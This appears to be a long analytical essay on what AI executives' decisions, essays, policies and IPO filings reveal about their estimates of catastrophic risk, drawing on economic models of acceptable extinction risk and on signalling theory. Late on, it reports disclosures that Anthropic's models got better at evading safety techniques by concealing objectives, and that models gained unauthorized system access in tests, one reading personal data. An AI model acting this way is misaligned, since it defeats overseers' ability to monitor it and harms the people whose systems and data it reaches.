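Some evidence bears on what the world would be like without Anthropic, and imitation is the easiest part to check. Anthropic published the first company policy that tied safety measures to the capabilities of its models, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies in their laws. This was one of Anthropic's aims, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of the 11 companies might have written such policies anyway, and a written policy may change little in practice. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. When the company gave up that commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it made no sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing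 ahead". That fits the suggestion that rivals copy the less demanding parts of an example.

The effect on timing is harder to measure and could easily be larger. In Gan's version with a 25 percent risk, a month's delay across the whole industry lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. A company that sped up the whole field by two months would add about 2.5 points, more than enough to cancel the 2-point benefit in the example. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk also implies that losing time could add substantially to it. To estimate how much a company has sped up the field, researchers would need to know whether its releases led rivals to spend more, launch sooner or shorten their testing. Internal schedules and budgets would be better evidence than release dates, since rivals might have launched at the same time anyway.

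Rivals' reactions also matter because a careful leader could make its followers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game about an AI race responded to whether their opponent had played safe or unsafe, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game have far less at stake than companies do, but if companies behave the same way, a leading firm that sets a good example also gives those behind it a reason to take risks.

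*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay revealed a delay in training at Anthropic. The delay is a small test of the claim that restraint by one company is dangerous. If rivals use the time to overtake Anthropic with weaker safeguards, that will support the claim. If they slow down too, or carry on as before, it will be harder to maintain that the risk without Anthropic would be 27 percent rather than 23.

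## Values under which accepting a 10–25 percent risk is coherent

An executive whose company raises the risk of catastrophe from 23 to 25 percent might still think the benefits are worth the two extra points, or even the whole 25. Whether that is consistent depends on what he values, and economists and philosophers have calculated how much risk several goals would justify. In their calculations, catastrophe means human extinction, the worst outcome the executives' percentages could refer to.

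### Greater wealth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption at a rate g each year and carries a chance δ of extinction each year. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume c forever. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at that level of consumption, and death counts as zero, expected utility is proportional to

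e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer adds utility in proportion to g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar, and loses utility in proportion to δ × u(c) through the added danger. The society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the condition because they scale the gains and losses equally.

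Jones sets annual growth, g, at 10 percent and the annual risk of extinction, δ, at 1 percent, so the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. If c is consumption relative to today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln c years' consumption. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

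Many economists assume that an extra dollar loses value faster than this as people get richer. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how fast, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much, and the value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1. That is still 6 today, but it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. The society should then stop after about 4.5 years, having taken a 4 percent chance of extinction.

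The answer is just as sensitive to the danger. If δ is 2 percent, the AI is worth running only until a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so even a society with logarithmic utility should never start. Jones says his values for δ are "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter.

Jones's second model is closer to how executives talk, because the society in it faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits under the model's assumptions.

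| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, on a scale where a year of life today has a utility of 6, infinite wealth can't raise that utility above 7. Wealth alone therefore justifies a risk of 10 to 25 percent only for someone whose utility is close to logarithmic.

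This reason is even weaker for the executives themselves. Jones observes that rich people should be less willing to gamble their lives for money. In his simple model with logarithmic utility, people should stop gambling once they reach 55 times average consumption, or about $2.2 million a year, so anyone who already spends more than that shouldn't start. A billionaire could still take the gamble on behalf of people poorer than himself. He might also mind risk less than they do, as Jones suggests of AI entrepreneurs in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

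Musk has said something like this without giving the calculation. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 percent and added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*. If he was weighing the outcomes by their probabilities, then by the two-outcome inequality he thinks extinction is less than nine times as bad as success is good if the risk is 10 percent, or less than four times as bad if it is 20 percent. But he may only have meant that the good outcome is more likely.

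### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and, at a risk aversion of 2, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The effect is this large because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra dollars do. Someone who expected AI to halve the death rate could accept a 25 percent risk without being unusually tolerant of risk.

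The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from life expectancy alone and counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it would kill everyone with probability x. Launching it immediately is then better for life expectancy than never launching it if

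(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent.

This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. By this measure, a 25 percent risk is worth taking if average remaining life rises from 40 years to a little over 53, which is far less than 1,400. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, that might add enough years.

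Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. A patient may do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, though, and his later models allow for this. Let p be the risk of launching now, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay, in years, is

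t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Someone who starts from 25 percent should wait about 2.8 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting for the first year removes 2.5 points of risk. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, but a quarter of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. Someone who starts from 10 percent should launch at once, because a year's research removes only one point of risk. If research removed just 1 percent of the risk each year, a person who started from 25 percent shouldn't wait either.

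In Bostrom's analysis, discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the 2.8-year delay to about 4.8 years, since it reduces the value of living for centuries. A better quality of life after superintelligence favors an earlier launch, but once the extra life is long enough, whether that life is twice or a thousand times as good matters little. He also allows for people who value each additional year less than the last. In his most detailed models, safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so it is often best to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

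He says explicitly that none of this settles what governments or companies should do. He leaves future generations for later work and lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong, such as by moving development to less scrupulous countries.

Amodei's account of his own motives resembles this reasoning. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later, that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago, and that "I feel the urgency personally". He also argues there for slowing down so that safety research can catch up. Someone who counted only the living and believed that research could quickly reduce a 25 percent risk would want both the cures and a delay of a few years. But Amodei doesn't say that his experiences justify any particular level of risk, and his concern for patients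 is compatible with caring about future generations.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out most of what people care about. Many want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation of their own life expectancy gives that no weight. He predicts that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom adjusts for this only mildly. Under the curve he takes from health economics, a person would still accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life.

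Another difficulty is that, according to one of Bostrom's footnotes, the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The simple calculation therefore treats a 96 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 96 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Jones acknowledges a related problem in his own models, which equate the death of a tenth of the population with a 10 percent chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

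Superintelligence and a normal lifespan may also not be the only options. Bostrom agrees that an effective anti-aging treatment developed without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer to build it, because fewer people would die during the delay. An executive who builds AI mainly to save lives therefore needs a view on how much medicine could achieve with safer, more limited systems.

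### Future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that a civilization spread across the local supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in getting there forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of decades would lose a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

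On this view, an executive who thinks his company raises the risk from 23 to 25 percent should close the company, however many diseases its AI might cure in the meantime. He could consistently build AI only if he thought doing so lowered the risk. Concern for future generations comes closest, of all the values considered here, to supporting the popular argument's premise that an executive who believed in the risk would stop.

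Häggström finds the 2026 paper uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom had already drawn the contrast in the 2003 paper. He observed there that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, and so has a reason to favor speed.

When Jones lowers the discount rate to give the future more weight, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too. This second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. The two differ because Jones's society must adopt AI now or never, so refusing gives up the longer lives forever, while Bostrom's society can have the same benefits later. An executive who cares about the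 distant future can therefore defend a 25 percent gamble only if he thinks there will be no safer opportunity.

Some people deny that extinction deserves this special weight. The online essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says that the case for judging AI differently from housing, medicine or war comes from *Astronomical Waste*, and rejects that case.

### Survival, ambition, impatience and successors

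An executive might also care only about his own survival. He can then apply Bostrom's arithmetic to himself, and the older he is, the more risk he should accept. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to his life. With 15 years left, he should accept up to a 57 percent chance of immediate death, but with 60 years left he should accept no more than 25 percent.

But he would benefit from a rival's superintelligence as much as from his own. Suppose he has 40 years left, expects 1,400 more if somebody succeeds, and thinks the risk is 25 percent if his company builds and 23 percent if it doesn't. Building then improves his life expectancy only if it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 13 months. So a selfish wish to live longer supports joining the race only if he thinks his company speeds it up, and critics accuse the executives of speeding it up.

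Ambition doesn't have this limitation, since nobody becomes famous for what a competitor built. Someone who cared only about going down in history as the creator of superintelligence would get nothing from abstaining and nothing from extinction, so he should build if there is any chance of success. An executive who is already famous has a legacy to lose, but if success would make it five times as great, he should still accept a risk of up to 80 percent. Häggström thinks Amodei's motives are probably more about glory and ambition than money. His evidence is largely the grand closing paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes that humanity can find the strength to prevail. That is thin evidence, since someone with no interest in fame could have written it. Musk's remark that he would at least like to be alive to see what happens is more revealing, but it expresses curiosity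 more than a wish for glory.

Impatience can also favor building AI if the rewards come before the disaster. At a discount rate of 30 percent a year, which is far beyond ordinary impatience, a 25 percent chance of losing everything ten years from now counts for less than a 2 percent chance of losing it today. But impatience weakens the case for building AI in order to live longer. In Bostrom's comparison between launching AI now and never launching it, a discount rate of 10 percent would reduce the acceptable risk from 97 to 19 percent.

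In June 2015, Altman told a technology conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". He did not appear to be joking, according to SIEPR. Taken literally, the remark is how a very impatient person might describe trading the long-term future for near-term gains. But Altman was making a prediction and didn't say the companies would be worth it. He went on to announce that he had just funded a venture in AI safety research.

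Finally, some people, whom Häggström calls "AI successionists", would not regard the replacement of humanity by AI as a loss. If an executive thinks digital minds would be as valuable as human ones, he might see what most people call a catastrophe as a success, and then even a high probability of it would give him no reason to stop. He would still have to believe that the particular AI that replaced people would be worth having, and not merely powerful. The best-known example is Larry Page's complaint that Musk was a "specieist", but the account is second-hand, and Page no longer runs Google.

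Some of these values are much more sympathetic than others, but most would lead someone to build whether he thought the risk was high or low. Someone who accepts Bostrom's simple calculation would build at a risk of 1, 25 or 90 percent, and so would someone who wanted only to be remembered or who welcomed digital successors. If an executive may well hold such values, his decision to build is very weak evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe is. But the fact that a value would make his conduct consistent is not evidence that he holds it, and he may never have compared the outcomes at all.

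### Risking other people's lives

A gamble can be consistent with the gambler's values and still be wrong, especially if other people bear most of the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. Jumping would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the taxi. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Häggström complains that Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. The same objection applies to the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is a good idea.

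Even a small risk adds up if companies take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate up to a 2 percent chance of extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", for the benefits of AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that if companies applied that limit separately to each new model, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would leave a 49 percent chance of survival.

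Häggström accepts that a society can't require unanimous consent, because if each person could veto any project that might harm them, there would be no power stations or airports. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit large technologies. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay on Bostrom, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

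A defender of building could also say that delay harms people without their consent, since those with incurable diseases may die waiting. This is a serious point, and a vote to stop would also need to take account of the minority who lose by it. But most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an existing one, and a failed launch could kill young, healthy people who have no interest in living to 1,000.

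The reply that rivals would impose the risk anyway is stronger, but it doesn't excuse the risk the executive's own company adds. In the example, that is two percentage points, or an expected 160 million deaths in a population of eight billion. Amodei grants part of the objection, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. But this falls short of giving society a say in whether a company may build the technology.

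## Cheap talk and costly signals

An executive's decision to build AI may reveal little about his beliefs, but he also gives interviews, publishes essays, makes promises and sometimes turns down business. Economists have worked out when such statements and acts should change an observer's mind.

### What a listener can learn from talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a listener can learn from it when the speaker knows something she doesn't and her decision affects them both. They proved that the speaker can credibly tell her only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further conditions, she learns more when their interests are closer.

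Suppose AI's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and a legislator considers every level equally likely. She wants rules as strict as the danger warrants. An executive knows the danger but wants the rules 10 points stricter than she does, perhaps because they would hurt his smaller rivals. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 10 to it, so she can't rely on his number. He can still tell her credibly whether the danger is above or below 30. If he says "below", she sets the rules at 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she sets them at 65. When the danger is 30, he wants rules of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any lower level he prefers 15 and at any higher level he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted the rules 25 points stricter than she does, he would say "above" whatever the danger was, and she should ignore him.

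How much anyone can learn from an executive's warning also depends on whether the warning is good for his business. If he wanted the rules 10 points weaker than she does, the dividing line would move from 30 to 70. She could then infer from his warning that the danger is above 70, whereas from the warning of an executive who gains from strict rules she can infer only that it is above 30.

A reputation for accuracy can keep people honest when they will deal with the same listeners again, but it works less well if listeners never find out who was right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is before a user decides whether to give it a task. The user sees how well the agent does only if she hands over the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. Warnings of catastrophe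 are similarly hard to check, because if governments act on a warning and nothing happens, people can't easily tell whether the danger was real.

Many statements can be faked, but faking them has drawbacks for the speaker. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), these drawbacks grow with the size of the lie. A liar may be penalized if an auditor catches him, may have to work to falsify the evidence, or may simply dislike lying. Almost every speaker in the model exaggerates anyway, and listeners allow for it, which puts honest speakers at a disadvantage. If listeners expect 10 points of exaggeration, an executive who truthfully says 15 percent will leave them thinking he believes 5. Speakers whose actual estimates are highest all make the same extreme claims, so listeners can't tell them apart. Speakers exaggerate less when the drawbacks of lying are larger.

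### When an act reveals a trait

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify able applicants before hiring them. In his example, able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and the same education costs able workers half as much effort and money. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, only able workers will get the education, because it raises pay by 1 and costs them 0.75 but would cost the others 1.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the workers learned nothing useful at school.

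An executive might give up a contract to show that he is worried about catastrophe. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Suppose that being believed is worth 4 to him, and that the act costs a sincere executive 2 and an insincere one 6, because the insincere one gives up the money for a cause he doesn't care about. The sincere executive gains 2 by acting and the insincere one would lose 2, so only the sincere one acts. If the value of being believed rises to 8, the insincere executive would gain 2 by acting, so both act. If it falls to 1, neither acts. In both cases, observers can't tell from an executive's choice whether he is sincere.

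A sacrifice that would be convincing from a small laboratory may be much less convincing from a company about to sell shares, because the company has more to gain from a good reputation. The likelihood ratio measures how convincing an act is by dividing its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under another. If 60 percent of sincere executives and 20 percent of insincere ones would do something, the ratio is 3, and an observer who gave sincerity a 50 percent chance should raise that to 75 percent. A ratio of 1 would not change the observer's opinion.

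Spence also noted that a signal that works for some jobs may not work for others, because one kind of ability can make it easier to send while another makes no difference. An expensive watch is good evidence that its owner has money, but not that he is punctual. Likewise, an executive's sacrifice is evidence only of the trait that made it easier for him than for other people, and that trait may be unrelated to how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

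### Paying now, later or only for a broken promise

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) described two ways a national leader can make a threat credible. He can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops, or tie his own hands by making the threat so publicly that voters would punish him for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon was puzzled that this reasoning seems plausible yet does not hold in every real case.

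Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more by separating when the sender incurs a cost from whether that cost depends on the sender keeping their word. The AI examples in the table come from a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping his word avoid or recover the cost? | Example in AI |
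|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | In advance | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Reducible costs | In advance | Yes | Investing in AI that is easier to interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of the chips in data centers |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Promising publicly to test models |

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another with war over territory. Each participant learned that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and rated how likely the country was to carry it out. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible under every mechanism, but a cost of 2 did so only when the country would get its money back by following through. The experiments measured what convinces people, which may differ from what should convince them.

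Anthropic tied its hands in this sense when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The promise added no burden unless the company had to pause or break its word. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, so it evidently expected a penalty it could bear. Observers who had treated the promise as strong evidence of fear had probably overestimated that penalty.

### Refusing unrestricted military use

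In the same month, Anthropic made a much more expensive decision. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere.

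Few companies would give up this much business for a principle they didn't care about. The refusal might also have pleased staff and private customers, but Anthropic could not have counted on that to make up for losing the federal government as a customer. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it counts against the view that they will give up any stated principle for money.

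The refusal is much weaker evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is. An executive who put the probability at 1 percent but detested mass surveillance would have refused the government's terms, while one who put it at 25 percent but wanted American forces to have the best AI before China did might have accepted them. A fear of losing control of AI could make someone more reluctant to arm it, so the likelihood ratio is perhaps slightly above 1. But refusing was easier mainly for people with certain political and moral values, so the refusal is better evidence of those values than of beliefs about catastrophe.

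### Whether warnings are good for business

Serazio regards the warnings as a sales pitch, but his own research only partly supports this. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found ordinary selling points such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If fear sold AI to the public, one might expect advertisers to use it. Investors could respond differently, since they are buying a share of future profits and may be attracted to a technology that sounds limitless.

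Other critics think the warnings are meant for governments. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention away from present harms by talking about future ones. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it. By that September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of existential risk and praising the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably never planned this together but saw that the story worked.

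Kayser-Bril's sequence of events fits his theory, but ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the call for a moratorium, and politicians might well have started to worry about more powerful AI without any help from executives. His theory also differs from the older charge that large companies want strict rules that small rivals can't afford. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, as Lovely recounts in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Kayser-Bril's theory that companies hope to avoid rules altogether would predict this opposition, whereas companies that wanted strict rules to shut out newcomers would have had some reason to welcome the bill. The opposition also counts against the view that the companies' leaders were sincerely frightened.

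Most heads of large technology companies have played down the danger. Besides Zuckerberg and Huang, Lovely quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Their companies did not suffer for it. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Zuckerberg evidently thought that warnings would hurt companies like his. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he met Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

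This comparison has a weakness. Amazon and Microsoft have large older businesses to protect and can sell AI as an improvement to them, while a young company with no product except AI might gain more by making AI sound momentous. Altman had that incentive when he addressed Congress in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, that he still left out the threat to human existence he had written about in 2015 and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and jobs. He apparently did not expect talk of extinction to help him with that audience.

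Yudkowsky and Soares also list people who share the concern without owning a stake in an AI company, including academics, members of Congress and the late Pope. Others, like Altman and Musk, were worried before the companies existed. These examples show that people can come to fear AI without a financial motive, so an executive may have too, but they don't show that any particular executive did. Yudkowsky and Soares are more interested in concluding that an executive's motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

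Public fear of AI is also a business risk for AI companies. Investors heard before Anthropic's offering that the company would list public hostility to AI as a key risk, according to a CNBC report relayed by Gizmodo. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, cites reporting by The Economist that AI leaders fear a disaster that would turn people against their products, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. This is a fear for the industry, and an executive could feel it strongly while thinking human extinction impossible.

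There is little direct evidence of how warnings affect investors, hiring or sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so its warnings have not scared investors away. But investors may have been attracted by its rapid growth, and might have paid more if it had sounded calmer. Amodei's remark that recruits mention responsible practices suggests that a reputation for safety helps with hiring, but he has an interest in saying so, and the recruits were praising Anthropic's precautions, not its predictions of disaster. Anthropic's stock was not yet publicly traded when its staff gave warnings in September 2026, so the effect of those warnings cannot be measured from a share price.

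Researchers could get better evidence by offering the same product to comparable business customers, with and without a statement that its makers fear extinction, or by examining the share prices of listed AI companies around the dates of well-known warnings. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether warning of catastrophe helps or harms an executive's own interests, and the answer may differ between companies.

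### What insiders do and what they report

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was more than talk, since he gave up his job. Quitting is easier for someone who thinks the work endangers humanity, but also for someone who has already made enough money or wants to do something else, so the strength of the signal depends on what pay and shares he gave up. The resignation is evidence of Coxon's own beliefs. Any evidence it offers about Amodei's beliefs comes only from Coxon having worked at the company and described what he had heard there.

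Coxon's account weakens the marketing theory. If executives and senior researchers were exaggerating for the public, they should be calmer in private, like the stock analysts who recommend a share to everyone and tell favored clients the truth. But Coxon wrote that many of them choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

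Others give similar accounts. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely in about 2023 that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found genuine concern. Axios reporters who had talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months thought these people sounded increasingly frightened.

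Executives can also have reasons to sound worried in private. An executive who needs worried researchers to stay has a reason to express the same worries to them, and in a company founded on concern about safety, someone who sounded relaxed might lose respect. The witnesses are also mostly people who chose to work on safety and are frightened themselves, so they may notice and remember remarks that match their own views. Even so, several people at different companies report much the same thing, and they had little to gain by making it up. Their accounts are better evidence of sincerity than any public interview. They show that some executives are afraid, but not whether those executives would put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent or 25 percent.

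Some people who take the danger seriously in private do not object to it. Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" and, according to several independent sources, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense".

Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, gave up less because he kept his job, but he did take some risk. Besides giving his figure of more than 10 percent, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what its makers intend. Most employees would hesitate to write that weeks before their company sold shares. But most don't work for a chief executive who has himself said 25 percent, and a safety researcher's work seems more important if the danger is great. Hubinger's statement is good evidence that he believes it, mainly because he admitted something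 his employer would not have chosen to advertise. It is also some evidence that Anthropic allows its staff to speak frankly.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must describe the risks to investors before selling shares to the American public, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Kartik's model suggests that this should make companies more truthful than they are in interviews. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. It acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". It also wrote that AI systems with more autonomy could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

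The length of a company's risk section is a poor guide to how much its executives fear catastrophe. Anthropic's takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as long as the one Meta published before its own offering. But much of it concerns matters such as lawsuits and computing contracts. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has given a probability of catastrophe close to Amodei's, though SpaceX's section is less than half as long.

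The law also mainly penalizes companies for understating risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that a company hid, but they have little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore include almost everything they can think of. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Hubinger had also made extinction harder to leave out. Before the filing appeared, a writer for The State of AI observed that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, one of its own senior scientists would be on record contradicting it. A company whose executives thought extinction very unlikely would probably have included much the same warning, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

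Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played the danger down. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. If he is right, Amodei's essays are more alarming than what his company tells prospective investors. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that Amodei warns of catastrophe to impress investors, although they read the essays too.

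Anthropic's specific admissions are more informative than its general warnings because other people may be able to check them. It told investors that its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. According to the disclosure, one used a password it found to take administrator control and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These admissions show what its executives knew when they gave their estimates, though people who know the same facts can still disagree about the odds.

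According to Mowshowitz, the filing also describes Anthropic's core business strategy, which is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger had named this process as the source of his fear. Anthropic was therefore asking investors to fund the development that one of its leading safety researchers considered most likely to kill everyone. This is consistent with Amodei's argument that a careful company should lead the race, but executives who didn't believe Hubinger could have done the same.

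### Delayed releases and outside inspectors

The 2023 CSET study included an early attempt to judge AI companies by their costly signals. It contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released something similar, with OpenAI, whose launch of ChatGPT had set off a rush among rivals. The study argued that OpenAI's frank report on the risks of its next model, GPT-4, did less for the company's reputation because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Altman complained about the criticism to Helen Toner, a co-author of the study who sat on OpenAI's board.

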